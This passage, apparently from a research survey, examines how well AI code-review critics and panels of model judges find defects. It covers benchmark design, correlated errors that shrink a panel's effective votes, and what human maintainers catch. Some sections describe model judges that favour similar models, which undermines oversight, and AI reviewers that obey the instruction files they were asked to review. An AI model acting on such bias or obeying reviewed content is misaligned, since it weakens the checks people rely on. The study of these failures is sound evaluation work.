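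Airbnb compiled a private list of vulnerabilities that it had confirmed and fixed in its own software. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, report that the best model found 57 percent of 40 vulnerabilities from this list when it reviewed the pull requests that introduced them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 42 to 72 percent. The researchers left out vulnerabilities that arose from several pull requests together, which would probably have been harder to find.

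Researchers who seed defects into code don't have to trace them, because they know where they put each one. Qodo's *AI code review benchmarks* describes a set of 25 difficult pull requests that CodeRabbit, a competitor, seeded with a known error pattern for internal tests. The catch rate on such a set applies mainly to that kind of error. Precision is still hard to measure, because the code may contain real defects besides the seeded ones.

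For CodeReviewBench's largest list, a language model compares each AI comment with the pull request author's later changes and counts the comment as correct if the two match. The researchers exclude pull requests on which no person did anything after the review, which are more than half of the total. Even so, a correct comment that the author ignores lowers the tool's precision, and a defect that both the tool and the author miss doesn't lower the tool's catch rate.

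The expert list of 136 issues has gaps as well. In 41 cases, at least three tools raised the same concern and the list didn't include it. If many of those concerns are real, the tools' precision is higher than the benchmark suggests. Most of the researchers work for Martian, which runs CodeReviewBench, and two work for companies whose reviewers it ranks.

The two lists ranked 11 tools similarly by precision (correlation 0.69), but their rankings by F1, a common score that combines precision and catch rate, did not agree (correlation −0.05). A team that picks a tool by F1 could therefore choose a different one depending on which list it uses.

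An AI reviewer can make mostly useful comments and still miss most defects. Pereira and colleagues found that 78 percent of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, Google's reviewer, were useful, but it caught only 8 percent of the known defects. Many of its comments may have suggested good improvements without mentioning the bug that later needed fixing.

### Trading missed defects for false alarms

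Two tools in CodeReviewBench show that a higher catch rate can come with more false alarms. Greptile had a precision of 73 percent and a catch rate of 37 percent, while CodeRabbit had a precision of 55 percent and a catch rate of 50 percent. If these averages came from one batch with 100 issues, Greptile would find 37 issues and raise about 14 false alarms, while CodeRabbit would find 50 and raise about 40.

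CodeRabbit makes about 39 more comments than Greptile and finds about 13 more issues, so only about a third of the extra comments are correct, a much lower share than its overall precision suggests. Using the invented times from earlier (10 minutes to check a comment and 20 more for a false alarm), the extra comments are worth having if each additional issue found saves more than about 73 minutes. The comparison is rough, because the tools reviewed different projects and a "false alarm" here includes any comment that the author ignored.

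Instructions can move a single model along the same trade-off. OpenAI's team could tell its reviewer to report only the most certain and critical problems, or to share as many findings as possible. In CRBugBench, a prompt asking for comprehensive reviews raised Claude Opus 4.8's findings from 2.7 to 4.4 per pull request. Its ten highest-ranked comments then caught 78 percent of the bugs known from human comments, up from 71 percent. The same prompt gave Claude Opus 5 about 3.5 more findings per pull request but raised its catch rate by only 1 point. It produced nearly 300 extra findings for each additional known bug it caught, though some of them may be real defects missing from the benchmark's list.

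Specialised security tools differ in how readily they report problems. Yang, Yang and colleagues found that OpenAI's Codex Security caught 8 percentage points fewer vulnerabilities than the same model in an ordinary coding tool, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code caught about 8 points more than an ordinary tool running the same Claude model, but it reported more findings and cost about ten times as much. The researchers didn't measure how many findings were false alarms, so we can't tell which tool offers the better trade-off.

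A better reviewer can have both higher precision and a higher catch rate. OpenAI's trained reviewer beat the general model it started from on both measures. In CodeReviewBench, a tool called Cubic beat Greptile on both.

### Critics for training and critics for people

AI companies also use critics to train models that write code. The critic scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring code more likely. Trębacz and colleagues say such a critic should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that means more false alarms. The critic can also use information about the task that a reviewer of real pull requests wouldn't have, so it doesn't need to infer what the developer wanted.

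The formula helps explain the difference. During training nobody reads the comments, so V is zero. If a false alarm does as much harm as losing one minute, because it wrongly rejects one attempt among many, and catching a defect is worth 30 minutes, the reviewer should object when the probability of a defect is at least about 3 percent. A reviewer whose comments people read needed to be 60 percent sure of an equally serious defect.

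False alarms during training can still do harm if they follow a pattern. A critic that always objects to a harmless style of code will teach the model to avoid that style. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained to please such a critic may write overly cautious or formulaic code. They therefore treat training the reviewer that people will use as a separate task. An earlier OpenAI critic, CriticGPT, influenced their methods, but OpenAI designed it for simpler tasks than reviewing whole repositories.

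Developers' reactions to review comments can help train a critic whose comments are meant for people. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues trained a small open model on records of which comments developers had acted on. It scored 6 to 9 points higher on F1 than the same model trained with the records reversed, so the reactions contain information about which comments people want. But reactions arrive only after someone has responded to a review, which is too late to score code while a model is learning to write it. The researchers suggest training another model to predict the reactions, though that model could learn to overlook real defects that developers often leave unfixed.

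## Do several model critics make the same mistakes?

Language models tend to make the same mistakes, even when different companies make the models. In three 2026 studies, panels of nine to 21 model judges provided about as much information as two to four independent judges would. Most of these measurements come from tasks where a model picks one of a few answers. A second critic can still help find defects, because one correct finding is enough to stop a bad change.

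### How many votes a panel is worth

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. In the main dataset, the model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each question, and their most common label counted as the right answer.

The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0 percent of the time on the main dataset, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. In Kohli's simulation, a majority vote of equally accurate but independent judges was right about 94 percent of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, while fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1 percent of the time. On the other two datasets, the vote was less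 accurate than the best single model, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

To see how much information such a panel carries, write each judge's result on a question as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Suppose that all n judges have the same error rate m, so that each result has variance v = m(1 − m), and that every pair of judges has the same correlation φ. The variance of the panel's average result is then

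(1/n²) × [n·v + n(n − 1)·φ·v] = (v/n) × [1 + (n − 1)φ]

The n·v comes from the judges' own variances and the rest from the n(n − 1) covariances between them. An average over k independent judges would have variance v/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the effective number of votes:

k = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)φ)

A panel of n judges is equivalent to n independent votes if the judges' errors are uncorrelated, and to one vote if they always fail together. The mean error correlation in Kohli's main dataset was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes.

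Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by n shows why adding judges soon stops helping:

k = 1 ÷ (φ + (1 − φ)/n)

As n grows, (1 − φ)/n shrinks towards zero and k approaches 1/φ, which is about 2.6 here. At this correlation, five judges are equivalent to 1.95 independent votes, 20 judges to 2.37 and 100 judges to 2.52.

Some of this correlation may come from ambiguous questions, since a model is marked wrong even when a large minority of people chose the same answer. But on the 179 questions where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. The best stable method Kohli tried for combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

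### Panels on other tasks

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked judges to pick the better of two responses. Its main panel had ten judges, using five small open-weight models (which anyone can download) with two prompts each. It also tested three of the strongest commercial models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) had models check, for an Amazon product catalogue, whether a description supports a claim, such as that a laptop stand is silver. It had 21 judges, using seven models from different families with three prompts each.

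| Panel | Mean correlation | Effective votes | Limit with more such judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine judges | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, ten open-weight judges | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three commercial judges | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six commercial and five open-weight judges | 0.19 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| Scarinci and colleagues, 21 judges | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

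A panel with more effective votes isn't necessarily more accurate, because the formula leaves out how accurate each judge is. Hossain and colleagues' three commercial judges had 1.4 effective votes, but their majority vote was right 93.3 percent of the time. The mixed panel of 11 had 3.8 effective votes and was right 91.5 percent of the time, because its weaker members sometimes outvoted the stronger ones.

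Scarinci and colleagues' panel scored about 95 percent against 92 for its best member, a better result than Kohli's panel achieved with a similar number of effective votes. The questions may have had clearer answers, but the method also favoured the panel, because the researchers accepted 89 percent of the reference labels without human review when the panel had agreed with them. An expert who audited 100 unanimous cases found nothing to correct, so agreement was at least a good sign there.

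### Giving the same wrong answer

The correlations above measure whether models fail on the same questions, but two models can fail on the same question with different answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

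Shared mistakes affect any model that judges another's work without an answer key. If the judge would have made the same mistake, it marks the mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether this bias extends beyond a judge's own family. They measured the similarity of two models as

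(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. All nine of their judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One large Qwen model, for example, judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and a large Llama model 67 percent. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51.

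Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Hossain and colleagues' results for newer models fit this pattern but can't establish its cause. If the pattern continues, each critic will miss fewer defects, but a second critic will catch a smaller share of what the first one missed.

### Voting compared with pooling

A majority vote is right only when most of the critics are right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that for 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of its 15 models answered correctly. The majority was right on only 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. Nobody could use the correct minority answers, because nothing showed which ones were correct.

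A review pipeline can instead pool the critics' findings and have someone check each one. This works when the findings are specific claims. If one critic out of three reports that an online shop's customers can read each other's invoices, an engineer can test that directly, so it doesn't matter that the other two didn't report it.

The two rules make different trade-offs between missed defects and false alarms. Suppose three critics each catch 60 percent of defective changes and wrongly object to 10 percent of sound ones, and their errors are independent.

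| Rule for rejecting a change | Defective changes caught | Sound changes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One critic objects, working alone | 60% | 10% |
| At least two of three object | 65% | 3% |
| Any of three objects | 94% | 27% |

Pooling the critics' objections helps less when the critics miss the same failures. Voting helps less when they share false alarms, because a majority can then object to the same sound change. Those shared false alarms do mean that pooling flags fewer sound changes for review, since the critics' objections overlap.

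*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested model critics on short programs that passed the tests their author could see but failed hidden ones. One reading by a GPT-5.6 critic caught 10.7 percent of the programs. Eight readings together caught 30.0 percent, compared with about 60 percent if their misses had been independent. Together, 20 readings from three different critics caught 48.2 percent.

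False alarms also rose, from 16 percent of the correct programs with eight readings to 36 percent with 20. Dong's full collection had 110 defective programs and 910 correct ones. At those rates, going from eight readings to 20 would catch about 20 more defective programs and flag about 180 more correct ones. A team would have to check about nine false alarms for each additional defect, unless it had an easy way to test the findings.

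Some shared misses come from an unclear specification rather than from how the models work. Those three critics all missed 57 of the defective programs on every reading. Two models that Dong used as raters judged that for 44 of these, the written specification didn't settle what the hidden tests required. Another critic given the same specification would probably miss those 44 too, but someone who knew what the customer wanted might catch them.

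### What two critics miss together

The joint-miss formula gives a rough idea of what a second critic adds. Suppose two critics each miss 40 percent of defects. That is fairly optimistic for hard cases: Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, found that three Claude 5.5 models working at high effort accepted 45 to 51 percent of wrong patches that had passed a benchmark's tests. If the critics' misses have a correlation of 0.39, the share that both miss is

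0.4 × 0.4 + 0.39 × (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.254

The two critics together miss about 25 percent of defects, but would miss only 16 percent if their misses were independent. The second critic still catches 37 percent of the defects the first one missed, compared with the 60 percent it would catch if their misses were independent.

The 0.39 correlation comes from Kohli's sentence questions and may not apply to finding defects, a caveat Kohli makes about code review. A model answers those questions by choosing from three labels, whereas a critic has to decide where to look. The correlation also covers every kind of wrong answer, which for a critic would combine misses with false alarms. The formula requires the correlation of misses on real defects only.

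*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports figures for defect finding itself. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and then seeded five defects in each. In one pair of reviews, Claude found 56 of the 150 defects and GPT-5.4 found 64. They found 35 of the same defects, and both missed 65. These counts give a correlation of about 0.31 between their misses. At that correlation, two critics that each miss 40 percent of defects would both miss 23 percent, close to the 25 percent from Kohli's correlation.

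The correlation is only a rough estimate. It comes from one pair of reviews, and the program that matched findings to defects by line numbers and keywords may have miscounted some. Claude's results also varied widely, with 56, 37 and 29 defects found in three runs.

Song also compared different pairs of reviews. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7 percent of the defects, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent. Part of this gain came from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces where every review succeeded, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52 percent and the mixed pair found 57 percent, too small a difference to be reliable. A team that already uses its best critic twice may gain little by switching one of those reviews to another model.

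Adding a weak critic to a strong one can sometimes catch more defects than adding a second strong one. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the commercial judges were wrong on 11 percent of the response pairs and the open-weight judges on 34 percent. The errors of two commercial judges had an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.07 for a commercial and an open-weight judge. By the formula, two commercial judges would both be wrong on 5.5 percent of the pairs, and one of each kind on 4.8 percent. If critics behaved the same way, a strong and a weak critic together would miss slightly fewer defects than two strong ones. But the weak critic would probably raise more false alarms, so adding it could be worthwhile only if the critics' findings were pooled and checking each finding took little effort.

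### When the author and the critic are the same model

Many teams use the same model to write and review code, as OpenAI does with Codex. A model that misreads a request while writing may misread it again while reviewing. AI judges are biased towards models similar to themselves, which supports this concern.

Finding a fault can be easier than avoiding it, because an author has to get every part of a program right, while a critic can concentrate on one kind of problem. *Broken by Default* (2026) asked models to review their own code for security flaws, using 89 programs that an automated solver had proved vulnerable. The models recognised 70 of the 89 as vulnerable. However, the test included no safe programs, so a model that labelled all code unsafe would have scored 100 percent. The result therefore doesn't show how reliably models tell safe code from unsafe code.

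*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether code review works better when the reviewer is a different model from the writer. Two models wrote and reviewed solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer couldn't run the code, and it returned a final program rather than comments. The table shows how many final programs passed hidden tests.

| Author | No review | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 |
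|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 91.4% |

GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 failed programs, so it found many of its mistakes despite sharing the author's weaknesses. Claude repaired 26 of the 33. Ten of Claude's programs failed, and each reviewer repaired three of those. The reviewers differed more in how many working programs they broke. GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's working programs, while Claude broke three. A critic that only comments would do less harm, because somebody could test its suggestions before accepting them.

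The reviewer's ability seems to explain these results better than who wrote the code. A reviewer could also ignore the draft and solve the problem again. Claude scored about as well reviewing GPT-5.5's programs as it did working alone, so some of the repairs may have been new solutions rather than fixes for errors it found in the draft.

In Dong's study, a larger Claude model reviewed programs written by a small Claude model. Given eight readings, it rejected only about 4 percent of the defective programs, compared with 30 percent for the GPT-5.6 critic. When Dong counted any reported problem, including minor ones, the order reversed, with Claude at 59 percent and GPT-5.6 at 35. The larger Claude model was mostly lenient, reporting problems in many defective programs but not rating them serious enough to block the program. Some of those reports may have been unrelated to the defects, since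 it also reported problems in 34 percent of the correct programs, compared with 19 percent for GPT-5.6. The two models also ran with different sampling settings. A team that sees a low catch rate from a same-family critic should therefore check its minor comments before concluding that it can't detect the defects.

### What makes critics more independent

Using different models usually helps, but the size of the benefit varies widely. In Scarinci and colleagues' panel, the correlation was 0.53 for the same model with different prompts and 0.34 for models from different families. Three judges from different families reached 91.8 percent accuracy, compared with 89.9 percent for three judges from one family with different prompts. In Kohli's panel, the correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different families, and the three most correlated pairs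 each combined models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between commercial judges from the same provider and those from different providers. The fact that two critics come from different companies is therefore weak evidence that they are independent, and a team needs to compare which failures each critic actually misses.

Kohli tried rewording the prompt, reordering the labels and sampling more randomly, but the panel stayed between 2.15 and 2.18 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced this to 1.94 votes, perhaps because they followed the same mistaken reasoning.

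Changing what a critic looks for can matter more than rewording the question. When Dong added one sentence telling a critic to find what the visible tests didn't cover, the number of defective programs it flagged rose from 10 to 25 out of 56. It may also have flagged more correct programs, but the sample was too small to be sure. This resembles the Bosch experiment, where two readers with different tasks found more than two readers with the same checklist. But Dong measured only the catch rate, so we don't know whether critics with different instructions would miss different defects.

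Starting a fresh session seems to make little difference to which defects a model finds. Song compared Claude reviewing its work in the original conversation with Claude reviewing it in a new one. On average, 60 percent of the defects found by either review were found by both, about the same overlap as between two reviews under identical conditions. The overlap between reviews by Claude and GPT-5.4 was 46 percent. The comparison of sessions is weak evidence, because Song couldn't check the records of Claude's reviews against its original output. Giving the reviewer new information may help more than starting a new session, particularly when the specification leaves out what the customer wants.

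Tools can supply evidence that doesn't depend on a model's reading of the code, like the test that showed the supposed OpenSSL vulnerability didn't exist. Rule-based checks can also find different defects than a model does. Dong put one fault, such as mixed units or duplicated rows, into each of 140 small data tables. A validator written from the tables' documentation flagged 92 of the tables, a model critic flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. The correlation between their misses works out at about 0.07, much lower than the 0.31 between Song's two models, though the tasks were different.

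In another of Dong's tests, a rule checked whether each number in a scientific report matched the report's records. It caught all 49 reports that contradicted their records but none of the 25 whose records contained the same wrong number. The model critic caught 23 of those 25, usually by working out the right result from the code. Tests that a critic writes itself give less protection, for the same reason that a coding agent's own tests do.

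## What do human reviewers catch that tests and model critics miss?

Human reviewers mostly add judgements that depend on knowing the project, such as whether working code fits its design or whether a new rule should exist. In one experiment, maintainers rejected about 60 percent of the AI-written changes that had passed their tests, although some of those rejections probably reflected strictness rather than defects. Model critics miss many of the concerns people raise, but they also find valid problems that people miss.

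### Maintainers reviewing code that had passed its tests

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The experiments found that maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts, would often reject AI-written code that does well on coding benchmarks.

In March 2026, METR reported on a study in which four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. The five models that wrote them ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both 2025). The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports that uses tests to decide whether a fix works. Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed those tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers' reviews of the 31 failures suggested that the tests rarely rejected good work, doing so on 1 of 27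 issues.

The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a change. They either accepted it or asked for revisions, and gave their main reason for each rejection. Averaged over the five models, the share of attempts they accepted was about 35 percentage points below the share that passed the tests.

Some rejected changes didn't fix the reported problem, or fixed it and broke something else. Better tests could have caught these. Others worked but were verbose or didn't follow the project's conventions, which tests of a program's behaviour can't detect. The reasons for rejection shifted as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing changes that didn't work. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would have failed the tests with earlier models passed them and fell short only on code quality.

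### How many rejections were caught defects?

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that a change was defective. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34 percent would become 50 percent. The adjustment reduces the average gap from 35 points to 24.

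Dividing by 0.68 gives the true share of acceptable changes if maintainers reject every defective change and 32 percent of acceptable ones, whoever wrote them. The two gaps together imply that about 58 of every 100 attempts passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23. The table shows what these figures mean under METR's adjustment and if every rejection was justified.

| Out of 100 attempts | With METR's adjustment | If every rejection was justified |
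|---|---|---|
| Failed the tests | 42 | 42 |
| Passed, but defective and rejected | 24 | 35 |
| Passed and acceptable, but rejected | 11 | 0 |
| Accepted | 23 | 23 |

The maintainers therefore caught roughly 24 to 35 defective changes that the tests had missed, compared with the 42 that the tests stopped. That is 36 to 45 percent of the defective changes that either layer caught. Their marginal catch rate is lower if some defective changes got past both. These figures count whole changes, and one rejected change may contain several defects.

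A second measure supports the lower figure. Maintainers estimated how close each change was to being acceptable, and they put about 85 percent of the merged human changes at least 80 percent of the way there. They were therefore less likely to fail good work by this standard. The models' average result on this measure was still 24 points below their test pass rate, without any adjustment.

The 68 percent is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. The true figure could plausibly be from 54 to 80 percent, which would put the adjusted gap between about 15 and 29 points.

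Other features of the experiment bias the result in different directions. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made them more lenient than usual. But each model had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can respond to a reviewer's objections and try again. The tasks were also small, with original fixes averaging about 17 lines. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports faulty tests in the benchmark and signs that some of its material was in models' training data. A model that has memorized the accepted fix will probably satisfy both the tests and the maintainer, so leaked answers could make the models look better to maintainers than they would on new work.

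### Newer models and written-down standards

No one has published the same experiment with the models of late 2026, but a newer benchmark, FrontierCode, approximates it. Lu and colleagues at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had the maintainers of 36 open-source projects write tasks and the criteria a solution must meet before they would merge it. Tests and scripts check some of the criteria, and a language model judges others, such as readability. No person reviews each solution, so FrontierCode measures how well models meet standards that people wrote in advance.

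One task asks the model to send every warning in a program through a single new function. The maintainer had made this a blocking criterion, one that a solution must meet to pass. Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The output was correct, so a test that compares it with the expected text would have found nothing wrong. But if somebody later changes where the function sends warnings, the first line will go to one place and the rest to another.

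Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), with 45.5 percent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8 percent. On the previous version they scored 54.6 and 53.3 percent. The new tasks require larger changes and have 43 percent more blocking criteria, so the drop doesn't mean that the models got worse. A solution scores zero if it misses any blocking criterion, and otherwise gets a weighted share of the points. The average score therefore can't exceed the share of solutions that meet every blocking criterion, so at most 54.5 percent of Claude Opus 5.5's solutions missed one.

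Some of the criteria test thoroughness. For example, a bug report may describe a fault in one part of the code when the same fault exists in a parallel part. A thorough developer would fix both, but a test written from the report would cover only the part it describes.

We can't tell from FrontierCode's scores how much a human reviewer would add, because the scores combine ordinary test failures with breaches of a maintainer's standards. But they do suggest that tests and model critics can apply some of what maintainers know once somebody writes it down. This takes a lot of work, with maintainers spending more than 40 hours on each task, and it covers only the problems they anticipate. The online shop's reviewer could have written a rule against duplicating the export module, but only if they had foreseen that an agent might do it.

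Writing the benchmark also exposed mistakes that human review had missed. Cognition says its checks often found subtle problems in the solutions that projects had merged, and in 80 percent of tasks the reference solution differs from the merged one. An AI agent found a security vulnerability in one of the merged solutions, and Cognition reported it to the project after people confirmed it. Some of the merged changes that METR's maintainers rejected may also have had real faults.

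### Instruction files, which no test can check

Agent instruction files specify how coding agents should behave in a project, such as which commands to run and which files to leave alone. They are written in ordinary prose, so no test suite can determine whether an instruction is correct or necessary. Review is the main check on them, but most changes get no substantive review.

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) collected 2,870 pull requests that changed instruction files and sorted the reviewers' comments into 16 kinds of concern. A person and an AI both reviewed 139 pull requests containing an AI-written instruction file. In 109 of these (78 percent), the person raised at least one substantive concern that the AI missed.

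That figure sounds worse for the AI than it is, because it counts every pull request where the AI missed even one concern. Suppose people raise four concerns about each pull request, and the AI has a 70 percent chance of catching each one. It would still miss at least one in 76 percent of pull requests. The researchers also don't report how often the AI raised a valid concern that the person had missed.

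Yang and colleagues therefore ran a second test. They took 1,912 concerns that people had raised about 446 pull requests, after checking that the concerns were well founded. Then they ran three AI reviewers on the same pull requests, with access to the whole repository. OpenCode, running a DeepSeek model, raised 3.9 percent of those concerns, Claude Code 3.2 percent and OpenAI's Codex 1.3 percent.

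The table combines the two parts of the study. The middle columns show what share of people's comments and of AI reviewers' comments raised each concern in ordinary use. The last column shows how many of the human concerns the best of the three AI reviewers raised in the second test.

| Concern | Human comments | AI comments | Best result in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling, formatting or layout | 2.8% | 19.0% | 2 of 76 |
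| Conflict with another rule or source | 4.5% | 11.6% | 8 of 111 |
| Command, path or link that doesn't work | 5.1% | 8.2% | 9 of 134 |
| Something missing | 24.6% | 5.4% | 27 of 648 |
| Too vague to act on | 4.6% | 3.6% | 5 of 123 |
| Wrong fact about the project | 7.8% | 2.5% | 10 of 199 |
| Rule that the agent may not find or load | 3.2% | 2.5% | 4 of 79 |
| Security risk | 1.6% | 1.8% | 1 of 38 |
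| Repetition or wordiness | 2.5% | 1.8% | 4 of 64 |
| Right content in the wrong place | 3.6% | 0.6% | 3 of 94 |
| No practical value | 5.6% | 0.4% | 1 of 146 |
| Meant for people, not the agent | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0 of 32 |
| Reference to something that never existed | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0 of 38 |
| Out of date | 2.8% | 0.2% | 5 of 69 |
| Rule or file that shouldn't exist | 3.9% | 0.2% | 5 of 98 |
| Job for a linter or other tool | 0.8% | 0.1% | 1 of 20 |

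In ordinary use, AI reviewers concentrated on problems visible in the text or easy to check against another file, while people more often asked what was missing and whether a rule was needed. On one project, a reviewer noted that a file referred to a directory the repository didn't contain, and guessed that it came from the project's separate setup instructions. On another, a reviewer objected that a section only listed the project's dependencies and did nothing useful.

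The second test gives weaker support for this division. Yang and colleagues describe AI reviewers as blind to concerns that require judgement, but the reviewers recovered few concerns of any kind. The best result for rules that shouldn't exist was 5 of 98, a higher rate than the 2 of 76 for formatting. Most differences in the last column are too small to interpret. The result for content with no practical value, 1 of 146, is harder to attribute to chance.

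Using all three AI reviewers didn't help much. Together they raised 132 of the 1,912 concerns, or 6.9 percent. They would have raised about 158 if each had found its share independently. All three had three concerns in common, but by chance they would usually have had none.

### Why the AI reviewers recovered so little

To give an AI reviewer credit, a judge had to quote a passage from its review that raised the same concern as the original reviewer and took the same side. That standard is hard to meet for missing content, which makes up a third of the list. An instruction file can leave out many useful things, and an AI reviewer that asks for a different one from the original reviewer gets no credit.

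The products were also designed mainly for reviewing code. In the study, 69 percent of pull requests changed other files as well, and a tool looking for bugs may focus on those. Codex kept 32 percent of its reviews below 600 characters. A model asked specifically to look for missing, outdated and unnecessary instructions might do better, just as Dong's critic flagged more defective programs once its prompt specified what to look for.

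Like other benchmarks built from human comments, this one gives the AI no credit for valid concerns that only it raised. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and say their result shows that the AI failed to recover human judgement, not that it has no value. They also didn't test how many of one person's concerns a second person would have raised.

Even so, the missed concerns seem to have mattered. Where the outcome was known, authors acted on 71 percent of the concerns that all three AI reviewers missed, compared with 55 percent of those that at least one caught. The researchers partly used authors' reactions to decide which concerns were well founded, which raises both percentages but doesn't obviously explain the difference between them.

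Instruction files may also be unusually difficult for AI reviewers. In the Code Review Agent Benchmark, similar tools satisfied 20 to 32 percent of the tests derived from human comments on code. One possible reason for the difference is that a coding agent automatically treats a project's instruction files as its own instructions. Yang and colleagues found several cases in which the AI reviewer followed the rules it was supposed to review. In another case, OpenCode praised an instruction not to use a legacy directory, though the directory didn't exist. A team could avoid part of this problem by giving the reviewer the proposed file as plain text and keeping it out of the reviewer's own instructions.

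### Which suggestions developers adopt

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI comments on ordinary code, using 278,790 review conversations about particular lines of pull requests in 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. More than 95 percent of the AI reviewers' opening comments reported a defect or suggested an improvement. Human reviewers did this too, but 31 percent of their opening comments on human-written code, and 17 percent on AI-written code, were questions about what the code was for or why the author had written it that way.

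A reviewer's question can reveal a defect, though a benchmark may not count it because the question itself doesn't report one. If the shop's reviewer asks why the agent wrote a new export module, the answer may be that the agent never found the old one. Human reviewers pointed authors to project conventions or existing code in 4 to 6 percent of conversations, while AI reviewers rarely did.

Developers adopted 56.5 percent of the code suggestions from human reviewers and 16.6 percent of those from AI reviewers, though AI reviewers made far more suggestions.

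| | People | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Code suggestions | 25,673 | 88,011 |
| Share adopted | 56.5% | 16.6% |
| Number adopted, approximately | 14,500 | 14,600 |
| Suggestions about defects | 616 | 33,019 |
| Share of those adopted | 53.7% | 16.7% |
| Number of those adopted, approximately | 330 | 5,500 |

Human and AI reviewers therefore contributed about the same number of adopted suggestions, though developers also had to deal with about 73,000 AI suggestions that they didn't adopt. The defect figures probably understate what human reviewers found, because they cover only comments that included replacement code. Human reviewers wrote replacement code in 21 percent of the conversations they started, compared with 57 percent for AI reviewers.

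An adoption rate doesn't measure precision. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI suggestions that received a reply but weren't adopted. Of these, 29 percent were wrong and 16 percent were unnecessary. In another 24 percent, the developer had fixed the problem in a different way, so the AI may have been right about the defect. Most AI comments got no reply, so the sample may not represent the rest. The human adoption rate may overstate precision, because a maintainer who makes a suggestion can often refuse to merge the change until the author accepts it.

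On average, adopted human suggestions made the code simpler and adopted AI suggestions made it more complex. The differences were very small, but they fit the METR maintainers' complaints about code quality.

People and AI reviewers mostly commented on different code, so the study can't show which of the AI's 5,500 adopted defect suggestions a person would have made anyway. Some comments from human accounts may also have been written with AI help. Measuring what each side adds requires having both review the same work, then checking the findings that only one of them made.

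### Counting what only the AI found

*Philosophical Dispositions as Behavioral Constraints for AI-Assisted Code Review* (Bansal, 2026) compared AI reviews of 50 merged pull requests with the reviews people had already given them. The AI saw only the code changes and a prompt telling it to examine them from four angles, such as whether the code was needed and whether its logic held up. It matched 143 of the human findings, missed 156, and made 451 findings that no human reviewer had mentioned.

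If every finding was real, the human and AI reviewers together found 750 distinct problems. A person reviewing after the AI would add 21 percent of them, and the AI reviewing after a person would add 60 percent. These figures depend on the quality of the AI's 451 extra findings. Bansal judged them by himself and counted a finding as false only if it was factually wrong, so a correct but pointless remark counted as a success. By that standard, he found no false alarms among the AI's 601 findings.

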